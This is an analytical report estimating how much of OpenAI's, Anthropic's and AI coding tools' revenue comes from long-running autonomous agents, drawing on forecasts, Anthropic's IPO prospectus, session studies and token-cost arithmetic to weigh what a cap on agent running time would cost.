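OpenAI's total revenue has so far beaten the 2025 forecasts, which put 2026 revenue at $29 billion to $30 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that the company now expects $35 billion. *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风”* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that finance chief Sarah Friar and chairman Bret Taylor told staff in July that the growth was coming from the GPT-5.6 models, the coding agent Codex, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for businesses. FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* estimates that enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter and overtook consumer revenue, which grew only 20 percent.

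OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. At the end of November, its annualized revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, was about $50 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the figure was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below what the company had expected. According to the report, the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was partly to blame. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over GPT-6.2 for coding, although he praised GPT-6.2's ability to use a computer. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI replied that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and pointed to its new cybersecurity products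 and the doubling of its enterprise business.

According to Landymore, OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by adding its income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data, so a busy month for agents can raise the figure sharply. In this case, booked revenue is broadly consistent with the annualized figure. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. To reach $35 billion for the year, it needs about $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, a pace of about $50 billion a year.

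OpenAI expects about $105 billion in revenue in 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already hinted at $100 billion by then, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025). If annualized revenue starts 2027 at $50 billion and grows at a constant rate, it would have to reach about $190 billion by December for the year's total to be $105 billion.

Customers seem to have wanted a better model at an acceptable price, and none of the reported reasons for the plateau concerns running time or persistence. An agent that can work longer might help, but so might one that makes fewer mistakes in a five-minute job.

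### FutureSearch's $62.6 billion from agents

The largest estimate of OpenAI's agent revenue comes from FutureSearch, an outside organization that helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading AI company speeds up its own research by automating it. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* examines how OpenAI could earn enough to fund that automation, which it assumes would take annualized revenue of about $100 billion by mid-2027.

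FutureSearch starts from OpenAI revenue of $6.6 billion in early 2025. It forecasts that consumer revenue will grow from $3.8 billion to $14.5 billion, and revenue from enterprise tools that assist workers from $2.3 billion to $17.4 billion. It doesn't expect much from the API, where competition keeps pushing prices down. Most of the forecast growth comes from agents, whose revenue rises from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion, a 125-fold increase in a little over two years. The three forecasts add up to $94.5 billion, although the text gives the total as $99 billion.

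Agents therefore supply 66 percent of revenue, mostly because FutureSearch fixed the total first and assigned agents whatever the other businesses couldn't supply. Its actual prediction at the time was far lower. *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) gives a median of $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80 percent interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. Agents supply $3.7 billion of that median, or 9 percent. In Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, called OpenAI's own 2029 forecast "highly implausible in practice". He thought agents would probably supply at least a third of revenue if OpenAI reached $60 billion to $90 billion by 2027.

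FutureSearch divides agent revenue among assistants, customer service representatives, software engineers, researchers, and knowledge workers such as analysts. It expects assistants to work under human supervision, as Deep Research does, and treats the other four as replacements for workers, priced accordingly. It cites prices of $2,000 a month for basic agents, $10,000 for software developers, and $20,000 for researchers with PhD-level skills. At $10,000 a month, $62.6 billion would pay for about 520,000 agents for a year.

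The scenario assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, that agents become reliable enough for complex work, and that OpenAI can charge a large fraction of a worker's salary for them. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with FutureSearch's own view that rivals can drive down the price of API access, since they can probably also drive down the price of agents built on the models.

The median forecast assumes more modest uses of agents. In it, 1.1 million people pay $200 a month for assistants, which brings in about $2.6 billion a year, or 71 percent of all agent revenue. The rest comes from customer service and knowledge work. FutureSearch expected no revenue from AI software engineers or researchers by mid-2027.

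### Which of these agents need to run for long

FutureSearch doesn't estimate how long the agents in its forecast would work, but their jobs give some idea. A customer service agent may be available all day without running for long, since each conversation can be a new session that looks up the customer's record. An assistant can schedule a meeting in minutes, but it would be more useful with persistent memory, so that it could remember that its employer hates early flights.

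An agent writing a report that would take an analyst three days needs a long task horizon, but it may not need to run for long. Large software projects involve longer chains of dependent decisions, though code and notes can record many of those decisions for later sessions. The case for long-horizon agents is perhaps strongest in research, where an experiment may take days to produce a result that changes the whole plan, and someone or something has to keep track of why the experiment seemed worth running. Even then, the agent could stop while the experiment runs.

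A cap on running time seems most likely to hurt software and research, the two segments missing from FutureSearch's median forecast. The scenario with $62.6 billion in agent revenue would include them. If all five segments contributed equally, an assumption made only for illustration, software and research would bring in about $25 billion, or 26 percent of the scenario's total revenue, compared with 66 percent for agents as a whole.

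### The forecast and the outcome

OpenAI's revenue passed FutureSearch's median forecast of $39 billion about a year early. By November 2026, FutureSearch had raised its median for mid-2027 to $95 billion, almost exactly the total in the old scenario. It made that forecast before the news of the plateau. Annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November and would have to grow by nearly 10 percent a month to reach $95 billion by mid-2027.

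FutureSearch's scenario may turn out roughly right about the total, but its forecast for agents is much harder to judge. Enterprise customers supply more than half of the $50 billion, which already exceeds the $17.4 billion that FutureSearch forecast for that part of the business in mid-2027. But OpenAI's enterprise revenue includes payments for Codex, which FutureSearch counts as an agent, and no public figure separates Codex revenue from the rest. Codex is also hard to place in FutureSearch's categories. It does a software engineer's work, but in the README example it hands control back to a programmer at the end of each turn, which makes it closer to a supervised assistant than to a replacement worker.

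### Agent revenue and long-horizon revenue

The Information's 2025 report describes agents as "AI software that can take actions on behalf of customers". This definition covers both an agent that edits one file and one that manages a project for a month. Some of the revenue counted under agents therefore comes from work that no plausible cap would affect.

A revenue line for agents also leaves out a lot of the revenue from agent work. When another company pays for OpenAI's API to run its own coding agent, the money counts as API revenue. When an office worker uses an agent included in a ChatGPT subscription, the fee counts as subscription revenue. So the 22 percent in the April 2025 forecast is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of revenue that depends on long-horizon agents.

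Even OpenAI would find it hard to tell how much of its agent revenue comes from long runs, because customers pay by the month or by the token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A customer whose agent uses ten million tokens in one six-hour run pays about the same as one whose agents use ten million in fifty short sessions, and the revenue looks the same in OpenAI's accounts.

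## Anthropic's prospectus: what customers pay for agents

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, gives figures for money that customers have already paid, whereas OpenAI's forecasts describe future revenue. The prospectus is also a sales pitch, but it is better evidence than a leaked forecast because a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a document. It doesn't sort revenue by how long agents run, but it compares what different kinds of users spend.

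### Revenue and customers

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). An amended filing on November 2 added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, and an operating profit of $974 million had become an operating loss of $567 million (吕 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). Anthropic attributes the loss partly to $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice.

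Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to the models, saying that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Customers seem to move quickly to better models. About 80 percent of third-quarter revenue came from models released since April, according to analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose discussion of the filing appears in 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. Like the explanations for OpenAI's plateau, these concern the quality of the models, not how long they can run.

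Anthropic earns more from usage-based charges than from subscriptions. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* gives first-half revenue of $13.1 billion from usage-based charges and $3.2 billion from subscriptions. The usage-based figure covers more than agents, because it also includes revenue from companies that use Claude for simple chatbots.

Existing customers account for most of the growth. The prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning customers who spent $1 in the third quarter of 2025 spent about $9 a year later. The measure excludes individual subscribers. Anthropic's revenue in the earlier quarter was about $1.4 billion, so these customers could account for up to about $12 billion of the latest quarter's $17 billion. The retention figure would be the same whether they bought access for more employees, ran more jobs, ran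 longer jobs or switched to a more expensive model.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the number of customers in each spending band. The last column of the table shows how many programmers, at an average cost of $13 each per working day, would reach the band's minimum spending. Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, reports that Anthropic estimated this average for Claude Code at large companies.

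| Spending over a year | Customers | Programmers at average cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | More than 11,900 | About 30 |
| $1 million or more | About 1,900 | About 300 |
| $10 million or more | About 250 | About 3,000 |

A year earlier, only about 950 customers spent $100,000 or more. A bank with 3,000 programmers could reach the top band through ordinary daily use, without any overnight runs. But the top five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. At $13 a day per programmer, each would need well over half a million programmers to spend that much, so these companies are probably building Claude into products they sell.

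### From chatbots to "Virtual Collaborators"

The prospectus, quoted at length in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), describes three main products. Claude Platform is for companies that build their own applications, such as a retailer's customer service bot. Claude Code, "our coding agent", plans, writes, tests and debugs software. Claude Cowork, "our knowledge work agent", carries out tasks for people who don't program by reading their files and operating their applications. Anthropic released an early version of Cowork in January 2026 and says people adopted it faster than they did Claude Code at the same stage. In September it began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot, so users can ask a question and then assign a larger job in the same conversation.

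Anthropic uses the name Virtual Collaborators for systems that "work alongside humans to perform complex, multi-step work". According to 华尔街见闻, the filing presents them as a third generation of products, after chatbots and "copilots" that run inside a single application. A Virtual Collaborator can work autonomously on a given goal for a long time.

That description is the filing's closest statement that Anthropic sells long running time. But a task can be "multi-step" without being long. The README job took several steps and might last a minute or two. The phrase "alongside humans" also fits the short, supervised turns that make up most Claude Code use. Merging Cowork with the chatbot will make the categories harder to separate, since one subscription will cover both a quick question and an afternoon of autonomous work.

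### Who spends twenty times as much as whom

The filing compares spending on different users of Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. In the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5 percent of Enterprise users with Claude Code cost about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month each.

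This comparison is easy to misread. The summary at the top of 华尔街见闻's article attributes the twentyfold figure to enterprise users of Claude Code in general, although the article itself correctly limits it to the top 5 percent. Rijo calls the cheaper group "non-coding" users, but it includes programmers who only use the chat window and excludes analysts who use Claude Code to clean up data. It presumably also includes people who use Cowork, so some of its members do use agents.

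The filing thus compares the heaviest users of Claude Code with the average person who doesn't use it. The $13 estimate helps separate the effect of using Claude Code from the effect of using it heavily. At $13 a day, the average Claude Code user spends $273 in a month with 21 working days, about 3.6 times as much as the average person without it. The top 5 percent spend about 5.5 times as much as the average Claude Code user. Multiplying the two ratios gives the factor of 20.

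On these figures, the top 5 percent would account for a little over a quarter of enterprise spending on Claude Code (5 × $1,500 is 27 percent of 100 × $273). The $13 estimate dates from the spring, and average spending has probably risen since, which would make both that share and the second gap smaller.

### How one person spends $1,500 a month

Customers who use more tokens pay more. Willison explains in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that the two companies now charge enterprise customers the same token prices as developers, instead of giving them steep discounts as before. An agent can use many tokens by working for a long time, but that isn't the only way to use many tokens.

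Long sessions are expensive because the harness resends the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a 100-step session sends 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 100,000, for a total of about 5 million. Ten separate 10-step sessions send 550,000 tokens in total, about a ninth as many. In practice the gap is smaller, because providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, harnesses shorten long histories, and each new session has to read some notes before it can start.

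Heavy spending is therefore some evidence of long sessions, but much weaker evidence of long running time. A programmer who keeps one session open all afternoon and gives the agent a hundred one-minute jobs builds up as long a history as an agent that works through the afternoon alone. By the same arithmetic, a horizon cap that forced agents to start afresh from short notes could reduce Anthropic's revenue from a job without making the work worse for the customer, who might then spend the savings on more jobs.

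One person running several agents at once can also explain heavy spending. The filing's figures are per user, so a large staff can't account for the gap. At the average of 20 hours of use a week, $13 a day works out to about $3.25 an hour. At that rate, $1,500 a month buys about 110 hours of use a week, which three sessions running side by side during office hours would more than cover.

Some spending also buys nothing useful. A consultant quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The anecdote is secondhand and the case extreme, but token bills measure consumption rather than usefulness, and agents that run unwatched can consume a great deal before anyone notices.

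The best evidence that customers want more autonomy comes from Anthropic's study of interactive Claude Code sessions. Over the study's seven months, the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, and people increasingly gave Claude whole jobs, such as deploying software or analysing data. The estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25 percent. Spending grew much more, with revenue retention already at 500 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the growth probably came from more tasks and users rather than larger tasks.

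### What the filing leaves out

The prospectus doesn't break revenue down by how long agents run, how often people step in, or whether agents carry memory between sessions, any of which would help a reader estimate the cost of a horizon cap. It also doesn't give the number of daily users, monthly users or paying subscribers, and it combines individual and business subscriptions in one figure.

The prospectus has 94 pages of risk factors, several of which apply to agents. It warns that models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and it also lists false answers, changes to usage limits, and the retirement of models on which customers have built their workflows. These risks matter more for long unsupervised work, where an early mistake can spoil hours of later steps and a usage limit can stop a job halfway.

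Anthropic also says that demand for Claude exceeds the company's available computing power. While that remains true, a cap would cost Anthropic less than the revenue from the runs it stopped, because the company could sell the same computing power to waiting customers. That excess demand may be shrinking. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites payments data from more than 85,000 American businesses showing that spending by the heaviest AI users peaked in July. Efficiency gains have a similar effect. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, so customers have to run two-thirds more tasks to keep revenue level.

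Anthropic's own research may be more exposed to a cap than its sales. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The November amendment adds that future models may soon cross a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, at which AI would produce two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. A cap that applied to agents inside AI companies could therefore slow development of the better models that customers keep switching to, even if it barely affected how customers use them.

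### The growth in the share price

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, describes a planned offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Two days later the company sold 980 million at $83, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Forlini reports that they were about 45 percent above the offer price by December 4, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

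Third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a year, is $68 billion, so the first day's closing price was about 26 times revenue. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year and the shares trade at eight times revenue in five years (25 times profit at a 32 percent profit margin), Anthropic would have to be worth $2.8 trillion by then and have revenue of about $350 billion. Revenue would have to grow 39 percent a year to reach that level. The December price requires growth of about 45 percent a year.

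Anthropic has also signed contracts on the assumption that it will grow fast. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion over the next 12 months. Computing costs were 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter. To keep that share while spending $70 billion, Anthropic would need about $120 billion in revenue over those 12 months. In *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) thinks the filing leaves open whether the company can keep growing fast enough to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. Anthropic expects its growth to slow, possibly significantly.

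The prospectus points to more than $40 trillion a year in knowledge work, but Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that this is not the same as revenue open to AI companies. Based on the filing's figures per user, $350 billion a year would require nearly 20 million people spending $1,500 a month, as the top 5 percent of Claude Code users do now, or about 390 million spending $75. The SemiAnalysis panel sees room for growth in the gap between ordinary and heavy users, and argues that not everyone has to become a heavy user. If the growth comes mainly from office workers who move from $75 to $150 a month, long-horizon agents may contribute little to it. They could contribute more if growth depends on tens of millions of heavy users, though those users could also reach $1,500 by running several short sessions at once.

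## AI coding: autocomplete, chat and autonomous agents

Software is by far the largest use of agents in Anthropic's API data, so if customers pay heavily for long autonomous runs anywhere, it should be in coding products. But these products also complete lines of code as a programmer types and do small jobs while the programmer watches, and a limit on running time would not affect most of that work.

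### Who holds the goal

With *autocomplete*, the model suggests how to continue the current line or the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept. The programmer keeps track of the goal throughout, and the model works for only about a second on each suggestion.

A *supervised agent* takes a small goal written in words, works on it for seconds or minutes, and returns control to the user. The README job is typical. Ordinary chat also belongs in this mode, because a programmer who asks why a test fails and then pastes the answer into the code still decides what happens next.

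A *delegated agent* works toward a goal for an hour or more while the person who set it does something else. It may have to abandon an approach that fails and try another before anyone checks on it. The person then reviews a finished change to the software or an unsuccessful attempt at one.

The one-hour cutoff is arbitrary. A half-hour run that nobody watches is much like delegated work, but it counts as supervised under this definition. So does a ten-minute run that does a day of human work.

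Each of the best-known products began in one mode and has since spread into others.

| Product | Autocomplete | Supervised agent or chat | Delegated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | Its original purpose, in 2021 | Chat and an agent inside the code editor | A cloud agent that takes on a reported bug and proposes a fix |
| Cursor (Anysphere) | Yes | An agent inside Cursor's own editor | Cloud agents |
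| Claude Code (Anthropic) | No | Its main use, in a terminal or editor | Cloud sessions and runs that a script starts |
| Codex (OpenAI) | No | Command-line program and desktop app | A cloud agent |
| Devin (Cognition) | Through Windsurf, an editor Cognition bought in 2025 | Users can steer it by chat | Its original purpose, in 2024 |

Claude Code launched in February 2025, quickly followed by Codex's command-line version in April and its cloud agent in May, according to a profile of Anthropic by Sacra, a research firm that covers technology companies. Anthropic's prospectus, as Rijo quotes it, presents Claude Code as an extension of autocomplete, in which the model "suggests the next line of code and goes further" by planning, testing and debugging. One subscription or token bill now covers several modes, so a product's revenue doesn't show which modes customers are paying for.

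### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, provides the best evidence on how people share work with a coding agent. The study used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in each transcript, classify them as planning or execution, and credit each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions set the aim, the general approach and the standard for being finished, while execution decisions included which files to edit and which commands to use.

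On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led Claude to take around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and to produce about 2,400 words of output. Occasionally, a prompt led to more than 100 actions.

Giving Claude more of the decisions lengthened these chains, but not by much. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions. Users who let an agent choose the plan are usually still there a few minutes later to check the result.

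The study also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. This rating depends little on whether the user is a programmer. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert at a task if they can specify exactly which reconciliation rules the script must enforce. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
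|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | About 5 | About 12 (expert) |
| Words of output per prompt | About 600 | About 3,200 (expert) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Sessions with at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

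Verified success requires hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved work that matches the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. The percentages are therefore low partly because some transcripts lack this evidence, and not only because the work failed. Most of the gain comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working grasp of the subject seems to be enough to achieve it.

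Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. Managers had a slightly higher rate than software engineers, perhaps because they are used to directing others or because they more often confirm when they have got what they asked for.

Anthropic draws both the expertise rating and the result from the same transcript, which may exaggerate the link between them. For example, a user who tells Claude to run the tests looks more expert and also leaves more evidence of success. Anthropic compares sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, which rules out some other explanations for the link but doesn't fix this problem.

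The findings on expertise are evidence both against and for a horizon cap. Experts get more work out of each prompt, so agents may run for longer as users gain skill. But experts also rescue sessions that go wrong, which they can do only if they are there to notice the problem.

### What each product earns

Anthropic said that Claude Code's annualized revenue reached $1 billion in November 2025, six months after its general release. In its February 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the figure at over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. The company has not given a figure since. FutureSearch (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments leave out revenue by product, so every later number is an outsider's estimate.

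| Product | Annualized revenue | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $1 billion | November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | Over $2.5 billion | February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | About $15.1 billion | 10 August 2026 | Outside tracking |
| Codex | $1 billion | January 2026 | Sacra's estimate |
| Claude Code and Codex together | $24 billion | November 2026 | Menlo Ventures' estimate |
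| Cursor | $2 billion | Early 2026 | Sacra's estimate |
| GitHub Copilot | No figure; 4.7 million paying subscribers | January 2026 | Microsoft |
| Devin | $73 million | June 2025 | Cognition |

The August figure comes from 鉅亨網's *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2% 後續留存率才是關鍵* (2026), a Taiwanese financial news report. It implies sixfold growth in six months, which is fast but consistent with the growth of the whole company. Anthropic's announcements, listed by Willison (2026), put its total annualized revenue at $14 billion in February, so Claude Code then supplied about 18 percent. Sacra puts the total at $65 billion in July, and the August figure of $15.1 billion would be 23 percent of that.

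FutureSearch relays this estimate from Menlo Ventures, which is an investor in Anthropic and has an interest in a high figure. If Menlo's $24 billion is right and Claude Code earned no more in November than in August, Codex would have been earning about $9 billion, nine times what Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates for January.

The combined figure still sets an upper limit on Claude Code's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's own total for the end of October. Even if Claude Code accounted for all of Menlo's $24 billion, it would supply only 30 percent of that total. Some of the rest also comes from coding, since companies such as Cursor buy access to Claude and resell it inside their own products.

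Cursor's revenue is harder to follow now that the company has a new owner. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, Cursor's developer, on August 14. The implied price of $60 billion is 30 times Sacra's revenue estimate from early in the year, and it reflects SpaceX's hopes for future earnings from coding tools more than what customers were paying.

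As a rough estimate, Copilot's 4.7 million subscribers would bring in about $1.07 billion a year if each paid $19 a month, the price of a business seat. Unfortunately, the figure for Devin, the product that most clearly started out as a delegated agent, is too old to compare with the others.

### Seats, tokens and credits

A seat is a fixed monthly fee for each user. Sacra lists Claude's individual plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month, with higher usage limits at higher prices. A subscriber can leave an agent running overnight at no extra charge until it reaches the plan's limit, while Anthropic pays for the computing. Long runs therefore raise Anthropic's costs before they raise its revenue. 鉅亨網 reports that changes to Claude Code's limits annoyed some developers, which suggests that they wanted more usage than their plans allowed.

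Large organisations can buy Claude seats from $20 a month and then pay for every token they use. 许, in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*, relays SemiAnalysis's argument that usage billing sets no limit on what each user can spend, so revenue can grow as a customer gives agents more to do. SemiAnalysis estimated that usage charges made up 75 to 85 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026, whereas OpenAI still earned over 65 percent of its revenue from subscriptions in the first quarter.

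Credits are prepaid units of work. In April 2025, Cognition sold credits for Devin, called "agent compute units", at $2.25 each. One unit covered roughly 15 minutes of activity, so Devin cost about $9 an hour, the closest that pricing for any of these products has come to an hourly wage.

Anthropic also charges directly for time in one service, Managed Agents, which runs agents on Anthropic's computers and costs $0.08 per active session-hour on top of tokens. The time charge for an agent that worked every hour of the year would be about $700, and nearly all the revenue would come from tokens.

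An agent uses far more tokens than autocomplete because the harness resends the history after every action. The calculation below uses Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. It assumes that an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, that each action adds 1,500 more, and that text the model has recently processed costs a tenth of the normal price.

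| Work | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One autocomplete suggestion | 1 | 2,000 | 30 | Under $0.01 |
| A supervised turn of 10 actions | 10 | 267,500 | 3,200 | About $0.29 |
| A long run of 100 actions | 100 | 9.4 million | 32,000 | About $5 |

The supervised turn costs more than 30 times as much as the suggestion. The long run costs about 17 times as much as the supervised turn for ten times as many actions, because its later calls include a longer history. In practice, autocomplete usually runs on smaller, cheaper models, so the cost gap between the suggestion and the supervised turn is probably wider.

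However, the number of hours an agent runs is a poor guide to how many tokens it uses. An agent that spends most of an hour waiting for a program to finish can cost less than one that works continuously for five minutes. Sacra describes a search of biological data in September 2026 in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours. That is about 221,000 tokens per agent, less than the supervised turn in the table if the count includes reused text. At Opus 5.5 prices, the whole search would have cost between $840 and $4,200, depending on how many of the tokens were output.

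### An estimate of the split

No company publishes coding revenue by mode, so any split is partly guesswork. The table's low and high cases refer to the share of delegated work.

| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex revenue | $24 billion | $24 billion | Sourced: Menlo Ventures, through FutureSearch |
| Cursor revenue | $2 billion | $2 billion | Sourced: Sacra, early 2026 |
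| Copilot revenue | $1.07 billion | $1.07 billion | Subscribers sourced, average price assumed |
| Autocomplete's share of Copilot revenue | 50% | 25% | Assumed |
| Autocomplete's share of Cursor revenue | 25% | 10% | Assumed |
| Non-interactive share of agent revenue | 15% | 50% | Assumed |
| Share of non-interactive revenue from runs of an hour or more | 20% | 60% | Assumed |
| Share of interactive revenue from runs of an hour or more | 1% | 10% | Assumed |

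Anthropic's session study excludes non-interactive runs, such as those started by a script, and gives their share only as "a substantial share of activity". Many of these runs may be short. For example, a company might have an agent check every proposed code change, and each check could take a few minutes. The figures for interactive use account for both the rarity of turns longer than 45 minutes and the extra tokens those turns consume.

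The delegated share of agent revenue is the interactive part plus the non-interactive part:

Low case: 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 3.9 percent

High case: 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 35 percent

Applying these shares to everything except autocomplete gives the following split of about $27 billion.

| Mode | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | $1.0 billion (4%) | $0.5 billion (2%) |
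| Supervised agents and chat | $25.0 billion (92%) | $17.3 billion (64%) |
| Delegated agents | $1.0 billion (4%) | $9.3 billion (34%) |

With every assumption at the middle of its range, delegated agents would earn about $4.4 billion, or 16 percent. There is no particular reason to think the midpoints are right, but the share reaches a third only if several assumptions are generous at once. If all inputs start at their low values, raising any one of the last three to its high value brings the delegated share of agent revenue to only 10 to 12 percent.

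Autocomplete's tiny share is the most certain result, because Claude Code and Codex account for most of the total and neither includes autocomplete. The $27 billion total leaves out Devin and combines a Cursor estimate from early in the year with a November estimate for Claude Code and Codex. If Cursor's revenue had doubled since its estimate, the total would rise by 7 percent and the split would barely change. An error in the $24 billion estimate for Claude Code and Codex could have a larger effect. The total also excludes what coding companies pay Anthropic and OpenAI for their models, because that money comes from the coding companies' own customers and would be counted twice.

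### Is the money moving to unattended work?

Programmers are moving from autocomplete to agents. Michael Truell, who runs Cursor, wrote in February 2026 that the editor had twice as many agent users as autocomplete users, whereas a year earlier autocomplete users had outnumbered agent users by about two and a half to one. He also said that agents working on their own in the cloud created 35 percent of the code changes that Cursor's staff accepted into its software. This is direct evidence that background agents do useful work, but Cursor sells these agents and its engineers are unusually keen to try them. The figures also don't include how long the agents ran.

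In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring systems, rose from 14 to 21 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, from about 10 to 20 percent. Some of this work would suit an agent that runs unattended, but every session in the sample involved a person, so the study can't show how much work has moved to unattended agents.

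Anthropic's billing provides another rough test. Unattended agents often run through the API, which charges by usage, so a strong shift toward them might raise the usage-based share of revenue. That share was 83 percent in 2025, according to prospectus figures reported by 华尔街见闻. Subtracting the first half of 2026 from Sacra's nine-month figures implies that it fell to about 78 percent in the third quarter, even as revenue rose sharply. Because subscriptions also cover some long runs and usage-based revenue includes plenty of work unrelated to agents, the lower share doesn't refute the claim, nor can growth in usage-based revenue prove it.

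SemiAnalysis credits Claude Code with much of Anthropic's growth in early 2026 and estimates that it produced more than 7 percent of all code commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. These commits look the same whether a programmer approved every step or left the agent to work unsupervised.

Anthropic appears to see a market for longer work, judging by its prices. Sacra describes the company's Fable 5.1 model as an option for demanding, long-running projects, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Opus 5.5. If customers moved their overnight jobs to Fable, delegated work could make up a larger share of revenue even without an increase in hours. But Anthropic doesn't say how much it earns from Fable, and Managed Agents, its service for longer tasks, is still in beta.

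Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warns that Claude Code can quickly become expensive if a company doesn't manage its token use, and reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost. 鉅亨網 puts Claude Code's growth in August at 5.2 percent, compared with more than 600 percent earlier in the year, and mentions competition from Codex and the complaints about limits.

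A company can cut token spending without cutting autonomy by switching to a cheaper model, shortening the history that its agents carry, or turning off jobs whose output nobody reads. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, which lets Cursor keep an agent working while paying less to Anthropic or OpenAI. Price cuts also reduce revenue without reducing autonomy. Anthropic estimated that its price reductions lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue.

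Still, unattended runs are an obvious place for a manager to look for savings. A programmer who sees an agent repeating the same failed steps can stop it after a minute, but an agent that does this overnight keeps running up token charges until morning. Delegated work therefore has to be reliable enough to justify the cost of failed runs as well as successful ones. A supervised agent is much easier to justify because it adds only a few dollars an hour to the cost of a programmer's salary.

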